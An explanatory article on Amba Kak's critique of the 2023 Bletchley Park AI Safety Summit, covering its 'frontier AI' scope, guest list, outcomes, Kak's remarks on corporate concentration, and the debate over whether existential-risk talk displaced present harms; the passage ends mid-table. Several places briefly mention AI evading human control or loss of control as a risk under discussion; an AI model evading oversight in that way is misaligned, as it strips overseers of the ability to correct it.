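# Amba Kak's critique of the "frontier AI" agenda at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit

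## The Bletchley Park summit, its "frontier AI" scope and its guest list

The British government held the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Ministers, company executives, academics and campaigners attended. Amba Kak, then executive director of the AI Now Institute, an independent AI think tank with headquarters in New York, took part on both days as a representative of civil society, meaning non-profit, campaigning and public-interest groups. Kak was the institute's co-executive director by 2025, according to its *AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Gives Remarks Before the UN General Assembly* (2025). On the second day of the summit, Kak warned the leaders present that a handful of companies were becoming too dominant, as the institute's *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak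 on Day 2* (2023) shows.

### Why Sunak called it

Until the spring of 2023, the government had little interest in regulating AI models themselves. Its March 2023 white paper left existing regulators to oversee how AI was used. Ministers thought it was too early to act on foundation models, large systems like the one behind ChatGPT that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks.

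According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on 30 May that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed it. All three also met Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, that month. They discussed how severe the existential risk was (the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced one in June.

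So the companies did press for the summit before it existed, which matters for any charge of industry capture, meaning that companies shape the debate or the rules to suit themselves. But a House of Lords committee had already suggested in 2018 that Britain host a global summit on the ethics of using AI, so the idea did not originate with the companies.

The official rationale was about timing. Matt Clifford, a start-up investor who served as Sunak's representative for the summit, explained it a week afterwards in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) hearing. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, then its best model, and Clifford expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment. He said that more spending reliably produced more capable models, but that nobody, including the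 developers, could predict what a new model would be able to do, and that by default almost anyone would be able to use it.

Sunak also wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation". But in a speech on 26 October he said that the country would not rush to regulate AI, and asked how one could write laws for something that nobody yet fully understood.

### What "frontier AI" meant

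The UK government's *Frontier AI* discussion paper, published the day before that speech, defined the summit's subject as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can do many different kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Its main examples were the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. It left out powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, because these do fewer kinds of task. The paper was a basis for discussion and was not government policy.

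The definition excluded narrow systems, which do one job, such as scoring loan applicants or matching faces against a police watchlist. It therefore left out much of the technology behind the harms that the summit's critics complained of. The event introduction in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance did allow for some narrow AI, chiefly where it might have dangerous capabilities.

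The term "frontier AI" had a short history in policy. People had used the frontier as a metaphor for technology before, as Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) points out, but the phrase took hold in its regulatory sense with a July 2023 white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*. In it, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote of "what we term 'frontier AI' models", meaning highly capable foundation models whose abilities might be dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They doubted that any model then in use had such abilities, and they argued that industry self-regulation would not be enough.

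Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* oversimplifies by crediting OpenAI with coining "frontier AI". The white paper had 24 authors, the first of whom worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, and is also a co-author of the history by Ritchie and colleagues. Several others worked at OpenAI, and some at Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so AI companies were involved with the term from the beginning.

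On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI adopted the term in a joint announcement, published by OpenAI as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023). They founded an industry body to promote safety research and share good practice, and defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". No product then on sale met that definition. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that month that "frontier model" was a moving target which kept existing models out of regulation.

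The objection is a fair criticism of the Forum's definition. Loose drafting may explain the wording better than intent does, because the Forum also required its members to deploy frontier models, and under a literal reading of its definition none of the founders did. The government's definition corrected this with the phrase "match or exceed", which brought the leading products of 2023 into scope.

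The government had meanwhile adopted the word "frontier" too. Earlier in the year it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, partly to give Britain AI capabilities of its own. On 7 September, nine weeks after the word appeared in a white paper, it renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, the technology entrepreneur who chaired it, explained the change in the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) progress report. He said that more capable systems might add to cyber and biological threats, and that a neutral third party had to test for this so that companies were not left to assess their own systems. The same companies had promised the taskforce deep access to their models. A ministerial statement of 19 September, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), also linked the new name to the taskforce's job of evaluating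 risk at the frontier.

### The two days

The organisers announced that they would concentrate on the risks of misuse, as when a model helps someone mount a biological or cyber attack, and of loss of control over advanced systems. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation mainly to other international bodies and national policy. Critics rejected this division, which the organisers defended.

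The first day had the broader agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme, published on 16 October, listed eight roundtables for that day, four on risks and four on what developers, national governments, international bodies and scientists should do. Three of the risk roundtables kept to the announced scope and covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. Election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality were all grouped into a single roundtable, the fourth on risks, about the integration of frontier AI into society.

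That one roundtable, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, still reached a stark conclusion. The chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) policy paper record its view that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The group on loss of control, under the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that the evidence could not rule one out for future models. The scientists' roundtable, chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser Angela McLean, raised Kak's own theme when it ended with a call to "beware of the concentration of power we have seen with the internet". On this record, the summit did discuss present harms, but gave them only a small part of the timetable.

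On day two the meeting split, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, chaired a ministerial track open to all 28 countries, including China. Ministers mainly discussed a joint scientific report, but also covered deepfakes and disinformation ahead of the next year's elections, according to the 2 November summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) series.

Sunak led the other track, which Clifford called "like-mindeds-only". The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) describes two sessions. In the first, a small group of governments and international bodies would discuss priorities for the next five years. The second would be with AI companies. China did not take part in this track. Clifford told the committee that this had been the plan from early on, because the session dealt with intrusive safety testing among security partners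 and because Chinese and western AI companies did not serve each other's markets.

The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement, which came out of the session with companies, lists ten countries and the European Union. It also lists nine developers: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google (listed separately from Google DeepMind, which it owns), Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

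### Who was there and who was not

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guidance lists the organisations confirmed for the whole summit. Sunak convened a far smaller group on the second day.

| Group | Official list for the summit | Sunak's table on 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 27, plus the UK | 9, plus the UK |
| Industry and related bodies | 40 | 9 developers |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 3 civil-society representatives |
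| Multilateral organisations | 7 | the European Union and the United Nations |

The figure of three, which includes Kak, comes from a report by the news site Axios, quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. The first column counts organisations. About 150 representatives attended the summit, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A month earlier, UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that Clifford was planning for about 100.

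Academia and civil society formed the longest category on the list, ahead of industry. The category was broad, including a British state funding agency, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the research arm of the AI company Cohere and nearly twenty universities and university institutes. Some of the campaigning and policy groups, such as the Centre for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, worried mainly about catastrophe, while AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League were closer to the critics. The list included no trade unions. According to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023), half of the 40 industry bodies had their headquarters in the United States. At Sunak's table, developers outnumbered civil society by three to one.

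People left out of the summit protested before it began. On 30 October more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter, which Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reports at length. Its coordinators were the Trades Union Congress, the digital-rights campaign Open Rights Group, and Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data. The signatories included Amnesty International, Privacy International, union federations with hundreds of millions of members, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge.

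They called the summit a "closed-door event" that focused on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They pointed instead to harms that were already happening: workers fired by algorithms, loan decisions based on postcodes, biometric surveillance, and discredited predictive policing. They also complained that big technology companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists. They wrote that workers and affected communities had no representation, and that civil society's involvement was selective and limited.

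The guest list supports the signatories' criticism about unions. Of the two adjectives they used about civil society, "selective" is the better one, since the list has 46 names in that category, including the foundation of one signatory, Mozilla. Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that most of the civil-society groups that came for the summit met at the British Library instead.

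The UK government responded to the shortage of seats by holding 24 events beforehand with bodies such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute. Being heard at these events in October did not amount to attending the summit in November. Some participants raised the concern that costly rules would favour the technology giants over smaller firms, according to the government's summary of the events, *AI Safety Summit* (2023).

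### What the summit produced

The summit's first result was the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the opportunities and risks of frontier AI and the need to cooperate on them. Some writers count 28 signatories and others 29, depending on whether they include the European Union. Sidley's *‘World-First’ Agreement on AI Reached* (2023), a law firm's briefing, gives the signatories as 28 countries and the EU. Getting both China and the United States to sign was the diplomatic achievement, though Clifford conceded that this had kept the text relatively high-level.

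All the countries present also backed a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, agreed to chair it, with an advisory panel of experts whom the participating governments would nominate. Clifford cautiously compared it to the work of the UN's climate science panel. The organisers wanted the report ready for the next summit, in South Korea.

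The third result, from Sunak's smaller meeting, was an agreement on pre-deployment testing, which checks a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Clifford told the committee that the nine developers had agreed to work with governments on such tests for their next generation of models. The wording in the chair's summary is slightly weaker, describing support for "appropriate independent evaluation and testing". The wording of the statement itself is weaker still. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in the capacity to run them. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, the successor to the taskforce, for that purpose.

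The statement sets no penalty for a company that does not take part, and it gives governments no power to hold back a model that performs badly. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding. Several participants at Bletchley were already arguing that such voluntary commitments would eventually need to be backed by law.

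## What Kak said and wrote about the summit

Kak's main complaint about Bletchley was that a few companies were gaining too much power over the economy and over the rules meant to govern them. A secondary complaint was the neglect of harm that AI systems already in use do to people. The record consists of an online event, a joint statement, a speech, an interview and two op-eds, dating from 30 October to 5 December 2023. Other people contributed to most of these, so not every phrase in them is Kak's own.

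### The People's Summit and the communique

The Citizens, a British non-profit that does journalism on democracy and data rights, held an online "People's Summit for AI Safety" two days before the official summit opened. The group's announcement, *The People's AI Summit*, lists Kak among the speakers, along with the computer scientist Deborah Raji, the algorithmic-bias scholar Safiya Noble and *The Terminator* producer Gale Anne Hurd.

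The speakers and organisers raised different objections. In The Citizens' press release *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders Call Out AI Safety* (2023), Sam Grant of the civil-liberties group Liberty complained that those in power were "fixated on speculation about the future of AI". Cori Crider, director of the legal campaign group Foxglove, complained that Sunak's summit ignored "the role of monopoly in AI harms". The first of the organisers' four demands was for competition that would break up monopolies. Kak is not among the eight people quoted in the release.

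The word "speculative", often used in summaries of Kak's position, came from Damini Satija, who headed Amnesty International's Algorithmic Accountability Lab. She said that week, in Amnesty's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), that the summit must not be "led by speculative discourses on 'existential threats'".

On 1 November, the summit's first day, twelve civil-society participants issued a joint statement, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023). Seven signatories were organisations:

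- the Ada Lovelace Institute
- the AI Now Institute
- the Algorithmic Justice League
- the Center for Democracy & Technology
- the Centre for Long-Term Resilience
- REAL ML
- Responsible AI UK

The other five signed as individuals: Raji, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, Camille Francois of Columbia, Chinasa Okolo of Brookings, and Marietje Schaake, who had chaired the roundtable on society. Kak's institute signed, but she did not sign separately.

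The surprising signatory is the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. Its signature suggests that the group was not simply opposed to work on catastrophe. The signatories asked governments to deal with "the full range of risks", starting with real enforcement of existing laws. They also wanted laws requiring independent testing, ways for people to get redress, legal liability, and powers for regulators to impose sanctions.

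They wanted to start with present problems partly because, they argued, a society without the institutions and powers to handle those would be unprepared for future ones. This argument is persuasive for liability law and powers of inspection, which a regulator could use on any model. It is less persuasive for dangers such as AI helping people make biological weapons, because a regulator would learn little about these from enforcing discrimination law.

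The communique's signatories also warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI risk would concentrate power further and bring in "regulatory mechanisms not fit for purpose". Kak made the same point about power the next day.

### Kak's remarks on 2 November

Kak addressed government leaders and company executives on the second day. The AI Now Institute's transcript contains a speech about concentration of power (control of AI's main inputs by a few companies) and a reaction to the agreement on pre-deployment testing. Kak seems to have given the reaction first, since it begins "Before my remarks".

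In the speech, Kak made "one simple point", that the world risked further entrenching "the dominance of a handful of private actors". Kak said these companies had accumulated data, computing power, talent and capital through the "surveillance business model", in which a firm profits from collecting data about its users. She also said regulators had let this happen by acting late.

Kak then objected to a "linearity and inevitability" in how people at the summit talked about AI. Kak said they assumed that larger models were more capable and paid too little attention to what those models need. Kak argued that each increase in scale raises demand for resources that few companies control. The examples were chips, in which Nvidia has a near monopoly; the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft; and the proprietary data of the big technology firms.

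Kak said that concentration was bad for innovation, national security and global equality, and above all for democracy. It also created single points of failure in finance, a warning Kak credited to the heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Bank of England. The speech was short, and Kak explained how the damage would happen only in the case of finance.

The remedies Kak mentioned came from competition policy. President Biden's executive order, signed that week, encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider rules for fair competition in AI, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had reported on how large language models could affect competition. Kak presented both as momentum "outside of this room".

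Kak was "one of woefully few civil society voices" at the summit. Kak wanted people who represented the public to drive the discussion, because the companies had a direct conflict of interest in its outcome. Kak also wanted the next summits, in South Korea and France, to be "designed to contest, rather than reinforce, concentration of power".

#### Tests for independent evaluation

On the testing agreement Kak was more positive, calling it "great to see global momentum towards independent testing". But Kak also called the companies' voluntary consensus "fragile", and expected it to stay so until lawmakers wrote it into national rules. A press report that the AI Now Institute excerpts has Kak praising the commitments, which is a little warmer than the transcript. Kak's support came with conditions:

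- Evaluators need the incentives and the resources to be truly independent of the companies.
- They need access to the systems, transparency from the developers, and legal protection for doing the work.
- Harms that they find must have enforceable consequences. A company should not release a system widely until it has shown that it has dealt with the risks and complies with existing law.
- Systems already on the market need attention too. "We cannot give the present a clean chit," Kak said, using an Indian English expression for a clean bill of health.

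The third condition is the most demanding, and the non-binding agreement did not meet it.

#### "Safety for whom?"

Kak said the fundamental question was how to define safety, "and crucially, safety for whom?" A laboratory can test whether a model will help someone make a weapon, but it can less easily establish what happens to a claimant when a benefits office starts to use the model, because that also depends on the office. Kak therefore wanted evaluators to study AI systems where people use them.

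Kak put this passage to the leaders in person, but it is best read as the shared position of the twelve signatories of the previous day's communique. Its statement that AI safety is "more than a purely scientific endeavor to be studied in lab settings" repeats the communique almost word for word, as does its demand to examine systems in context.

Kak ended the reaction by citing a speech that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave at the US embassy in London on 1 November. According to Kak, Harris said that the risks of an elderly person losing healthcare coverage, or of false imprisonment because of facial recognition, were existential. *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023) includes both cases, along with a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfakes and a public that can no longer tell fact from fiction. When a faulty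 algorithm removes an elderly man from his health plan, Harris asked, "is that not existential for him?"

But Harris had begun with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, which "could endanger the very existence of humanity" and which "demand global action". Harris said safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Kak cited only the half about individuals. The whole speech supports adding present harms to the agenda, but not replacing catastrophic ones with them. Harris also stretched the word "existential", which normally refers to humanity's survival. That is effective rhetoric about whose suffering counts, but it does not help a government decide how to divide its effort between the two kinds of risk.

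Harris agreed with Kak about voluntary commitments. Harris said they were "an initial step" because, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing. Harris called for legislation.

### The interview and the two op-eds

Kak's harshest words about the summit appeared the same day in TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023). "There has been a complete industry capture of this conversation," Kak said, "and in many ways this summit reflects that." Kak applied the word "complete" to the wider conversation about AI and judged the summit itself more mildly. Kak added that calling for regulation was not enough, because if industry set the tone, the result would be "regulation that further entrenches industry interests".

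Later in the article Kak was more favourable. The summit had at first seemed "almost entirely focused on looking-out-at-the-horizon types of harms", but its scope seemed to have widened late in the process to include nearer-term risks, and Kak welcomed this. Kak concluded from the Bletchley Declaration that governments needed to deal with the near term, which was "not disconnected from the long-term". These comments fit poorly with the charge of complete capture, because critics could hardly have got the agenda widened if the companies had controlled the whole conversation and wanted to keep present harms out of it.

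The excerpt of the article on the AI Now Institute's website stops after the sentence about entrenching industry interests. It leaves out that Kak welcomed the wider scope, so people who read the interview there saw only the harsher part.

Later in November, Kak and Sarah Myers West, then AI Now's managing director, wrote an op-ed for The Atlantic. According to *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, a library entry by the Canadian inclusive-design project We Count, they argued that discussions about AI are often far removed from how people use it, and that AI already poses economic and physical threats that fall hardest on the most vulnerable. Of everything Kak published that autumn, the op-ed comes closest to the familiar complaint about remote risks.

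Kak wrote the last piece, *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*, with Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. It appeared in MIT Technology Review on 5 December and responded to a crisis at OpenAI, whose board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November and taken him back within days. They argued that "there is no AI without Big Tech", because almost every start-up and research laboratory trained its models on the computers of Microsoft, Amazon or Google and relied on the same companies to reach customers.

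Kak and her co-authors used OpenAI as their main example. OpenAI had licensed its models exclusively to Microsoft in exchange for computing power, and when OpenAI's board removed Altman, Microsoft backed him and offered to hire any staff who wanted to leave. They took this as proof that "those with the money make the rules". The episode is good evidence of Microsoft's influence, but it also showed the power of employees with scarce skills, since the offer mattered only because OpenAI's staff were willing to leave.

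Kak and her co-authors anticipated the reply that open-source AI, which others can download and adapt, would spread power more widely. They granted that it had benefits, including transparency, but argued that it could not end the concentration of power in the field "on its own" because many open-source projects depended on computing credits or revenue-sharing deals with the same large technology companies.

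The authors thought that regulation could help, but warned that government policy "often winds up entrenching, rather than mitigating" the power of these companies. They gave the example of Microsoft, which had just announced a £2.5 billion investment in UK cloud infrastructure while the competition regulator was investigating the cloud market. Sunak praised the investment, but the op-ed calls it "a clear attempt to blunt" the investigation. The timing is suggestive, but Microsoft also had a commercial reason to build data centres during an AI boom, and the authors offered no evidence about its motives.

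### The argument in steps

Put together, the statements make a single argument:

1. The largest models need computing power, cloud services and data that few companies control. The more the field relies on scale, the more everyone else depends on those companies.
2. The same companies, and the developers tied to them, can then set the terms of the policy debate. AI Now's one-line summary of the December op-ed warns that they will use their position "to set the policy agenda for AI", as the AI Now Institute puts it.
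3. Rules made on those terms protect the companies, even when the rules look strict.
4. Meanwhile, people harmed by the systems of today wait for help.

Kak gave the most detail in support of the first step. The third step needs an explanation of how a strict rule could help the firms it binds, and Myers West had given one several months before the summit. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, several speakers proposed requiring AI developers to have a licence. Myers West afterwards predicted a "superficial checkbox exercise". In the AI Now Institute's *The Senate’s hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*, an excerpt from The Verge, Myers West explained that licensed companies could carry on as before without facing real liability when their systems went wrong.

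The move from the second step to the third is the easiest to dispute. A company may support a rule because the rule benefits it, because the danger is real, or both. To prove capture, a critic has to show that the companies' influence made the rules worse for the public than they would otherwise have been. At Bletchley, Kak asserted this without trying to prove it.

Every step of the argument is compatible with the catastrophic risks being real. Someone who thinks a future model could cause a disaster might be especially worried about letting its developers write the safety rules. The first three steps could also be right even if the fourth is wrong, because companies could dominate policy even if governments dealt promptly with present harms.

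### How the common summary differs

In the published remarks of 2 November, Kak never uses the word "speculative" and uses "frontier" only once, in the line about the clean chit, without criticizing the term. The remarks therefore do not support the wording of a common simplification of Kak's position, that the term "frontier AI" privileges speculative risks over real ones. Reporters at the time understood that power was the main point: AI Now excerpts two press accounts of the remarks, one of them from a week later, and both quote the sentence about a handful of private actors.

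The summary still has some basis. Kak said that early signals pointed to a summit about distant harms, and the Atlantic op-ed argued for attention to current ones. In The Verge, Myers West had accused industry figures of using talk of future AI to "position accountability right out into the future". But the dismissive language came from other critics. *Rishi Sunak's AI plan has no teeth*, a November opinion piece in The Guardian, complained of "far-fetched existential risks", though it described the summit's biggest failure as offering nothing meaningful on reining in dominant corporations.

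Criticism of the term itself comes from other writers, such as Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh. In *The harms of terminology*, published in the journal AI and Ethics in 2024, Helfrich argued that people should reject the term "frontier AI" altogether because the word "frontier" is tied to a history of colonial conquest and the label draws attention to hypothetical future dangers and away from existing harm.

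There is a reasonable case that such labels matter. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that terms and definitions can affect policy agendas and how well laws work, and expects people to contest them. In the term's favor, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced current models, but warns that governance should not deal with those models alone.

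Helfrich's and Kak's criticisms lead to different remedies. If Helfrich is right, governments should choose another term. Kak's argument implies that a new term would change little, because a summit on "advanced AI" with the same companies taking part would have the same problem. Kak asked for competition policy, binding rules and different participants.

### The argument since 2023

AI Now restated the case at length in June 2025 in *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), which kept the focus on the large companies. *Artificial Power* argues in its executive summary that the public will not be able to hold the industry to account unless it contends with the power of firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta.

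The report discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI) more than Kak did in her Bletchley remarks. AGI is usually defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of task. The report's chapter *The AGI Mythology*, published by the AI Now Institute, argues that the promise of imminent AGI is "tilting the scales" in many debates about AI's effects on society. It says this promise makes the industry's current path look inevitable, and essential for prosperity and American dominance.

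This develops the 2023 complaint about "linearity and inevitability". At Bletchley, talk of very powerful AI had served as a reason for safety testing, but by 2025 AI Now was more concerned that it served as a reason to let the companies build. The argument is about the political effect of promising AGI, so it could hold even if the companies are right about how soon AGI will arrive. If they are right, though, "mythology" is a poor name for the forecast, and governments would need to prepare for such systems whoever owned them.

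The report also kept the concern for people on whom AI is used. Fortune quoted its line that AI "isn't just being used by us, it's being used on us", which the AI Now Institute also excerpts. The line is close to Kak's question at Bletchley about whose safety was at stake.

In July 2025 the US Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Kak had argued against the proposal, and saw its defeat as a sign of "a much broader and more diverse coalition" for regulation. In the AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium’s defeat may signal a new political era*, Kak said that the coalition's members could easily agree on what they opposed but would find it harder to settle what they wanted.

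## Whether attention to future risks displaced present harms

The organisers of the Bletchley summit denied neglecting people whom AI was already harming, and said they were dividing the work with other forums. The UK government wrote in its guidance for the event that misuse and loss of control needed an urgent international conversation, and that leaving bias and misinformation to other forums was "not to minimise" them. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating work in forums such as the G7.

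This defence depends on how much the other forums were doing. The European Union was finishing a law with bans and large fines, but Britain had left the EU. The G7 published a code of conduct for AI companies two days before the summit, but it was voluntary. Britain's own white paper of March 2023 left AI oversight to existing regulators. Someone in Britain treated unfairly by an algorithm could still use existing law, but gained nothing new when present harms were left to other forums.

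At a hearing a week after the summit, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee put the complaint to Clifford and to Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department. Asked whether biased AI was a safety risk, Clifford replied, "I think it is a safety risk." Clifford also rejected the contrast between long-term and short-term risks, arguing that 12 months was a long time in AI. Clifford disputed reports that the organisers had excluded bias, saying that one roundtable had opened with a demonstration of it, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the user was working class.

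Mian said that the press had "massively oversold" the split between civil-society groups worried about the present and companies worried about extinction. The mix of signatories on the civil-society communique supports Mian's view, as does Kak's welcome for the summit's late widening. But Clifford conceded that there was still a big open question about how far bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety issues.

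### The case for preparing early

Safety researchers had a different reason for the focus. They thought governments needed to prepare before a danger arrived. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in the same article that nobody should "wait till the eve of AGI" to discuss its risks. He thought understanding the longer-term risk was just as important as dealing with bias and disinformation. Sunak made a similar case in his 26 October speech, which Computer Weekly reported. He said people did not need to be "losing sleep" over existential risk yet, but the consequences would be very serious if it came about.

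Hassabis ran a company with a commercial stake in the debate. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan were doctoral students who had helped draft the May 2023 statement on extinction and collect signatures for it. The objection they heard most often was that the statement distracted from present harms. In their TIME essay *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they replied that present harms and extinction risks have common causes.

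One cause of present harms from AI is that developers do not know how to build systems that reliably do what they intend. Brauner and Chan gave the example of an algorithm meant to direct healthcare to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a proxy for need, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it discriminated against them. Another cause is pressure to deploy systems quickly, with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles in the name of efficiency, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expected both causes to do far more damage once systems could outperform people at planning and persuasion. They thought that even if such systems were twenty years away, there was little time to build international institutions.

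Brauner and Chan proposed independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, more public money for safety research and democratic control over the supply of computing power and data. The last proposal is close to what Kak wanted. The argument from common causes works well for audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day catch a model that evades control. It works less well for the specialised tests that came out of Bletchley, because checking whether a model can help with a biological weapon does not help a family that a tax office has wrongly accused. Brauner and Chan accepted that the two kinds of work sometimes differ.

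In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) responded to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that had urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argued that, in general, the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggested this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten the species. Many AI researchers estimate a far higher risk. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction.

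Price wanted governments to deal with both future risks and present harms. Price's principle is a good answer to anyone who wants to drop the subject of future risks, but it does not settle how much of a two-day summit those risks should get, because that also depends on what a summit can achieve and because present harms are certain.

These replies addressed a complaint that many people shared in 2023, rather than Kak's in particular, and they left a deeper disagreement unresolved. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) argues that the two supposed camps have much in common, including distrust of technology companies, and differ mainly over how likely uncontrollable AI is. It describes one side as expecting such systems to become possible eventually, and the other as putting the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. Kak's argument at Bletchley did not depend on which side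 was right.

### What the critics meant by distraction

Most of the critics accepted that people can worry about both future risks and present harms, but argued that officials have limited time and parliaments pass a limited number of laws. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute made this argument in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023). He said that a decade of research had already produced technical and policy remedies for the risks of existing systems, and that the summit had in effect ignored them in favour of more research. On this view, frontier AI should not become "an excuse to avoid regulating the well-established harms of today's AI systems".

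Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day and thought the summit was a very good idea, but worried about how the debate would affect "the balance of finite effort". In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Martin pointed to earlier decades, when governments prepared for a "Cyber 9/11", a single catastrophic attack that never came, while paying less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals and hostile states steal data and disrupt public services every day.

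The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reached a similar view of British policy in February 2024. It concluded that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). The committee wanted more work on near-term security and societal risks, but it also wanted more emphasis on AI's opportunities, which Kak was not asking for.

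*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out three conditions that must hold for talk of existential risk to have displaced work on present harms: the alleged effect must exist, talk of existential risk must have caused it, and it must have drawn effort away from current harms. The second condition is often the hardest to meet. For example, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment in AI. Talk of existential risk could still distract, according to the same paper, if it is very abstract, deals only with systems that do not exist and explicitly plays down current harms.

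### Experiments on public concern

The best test of the distraction claim so far concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

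Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, assigned people to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on one topic, either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news stories in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

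The existential headlines, as intended, raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
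|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

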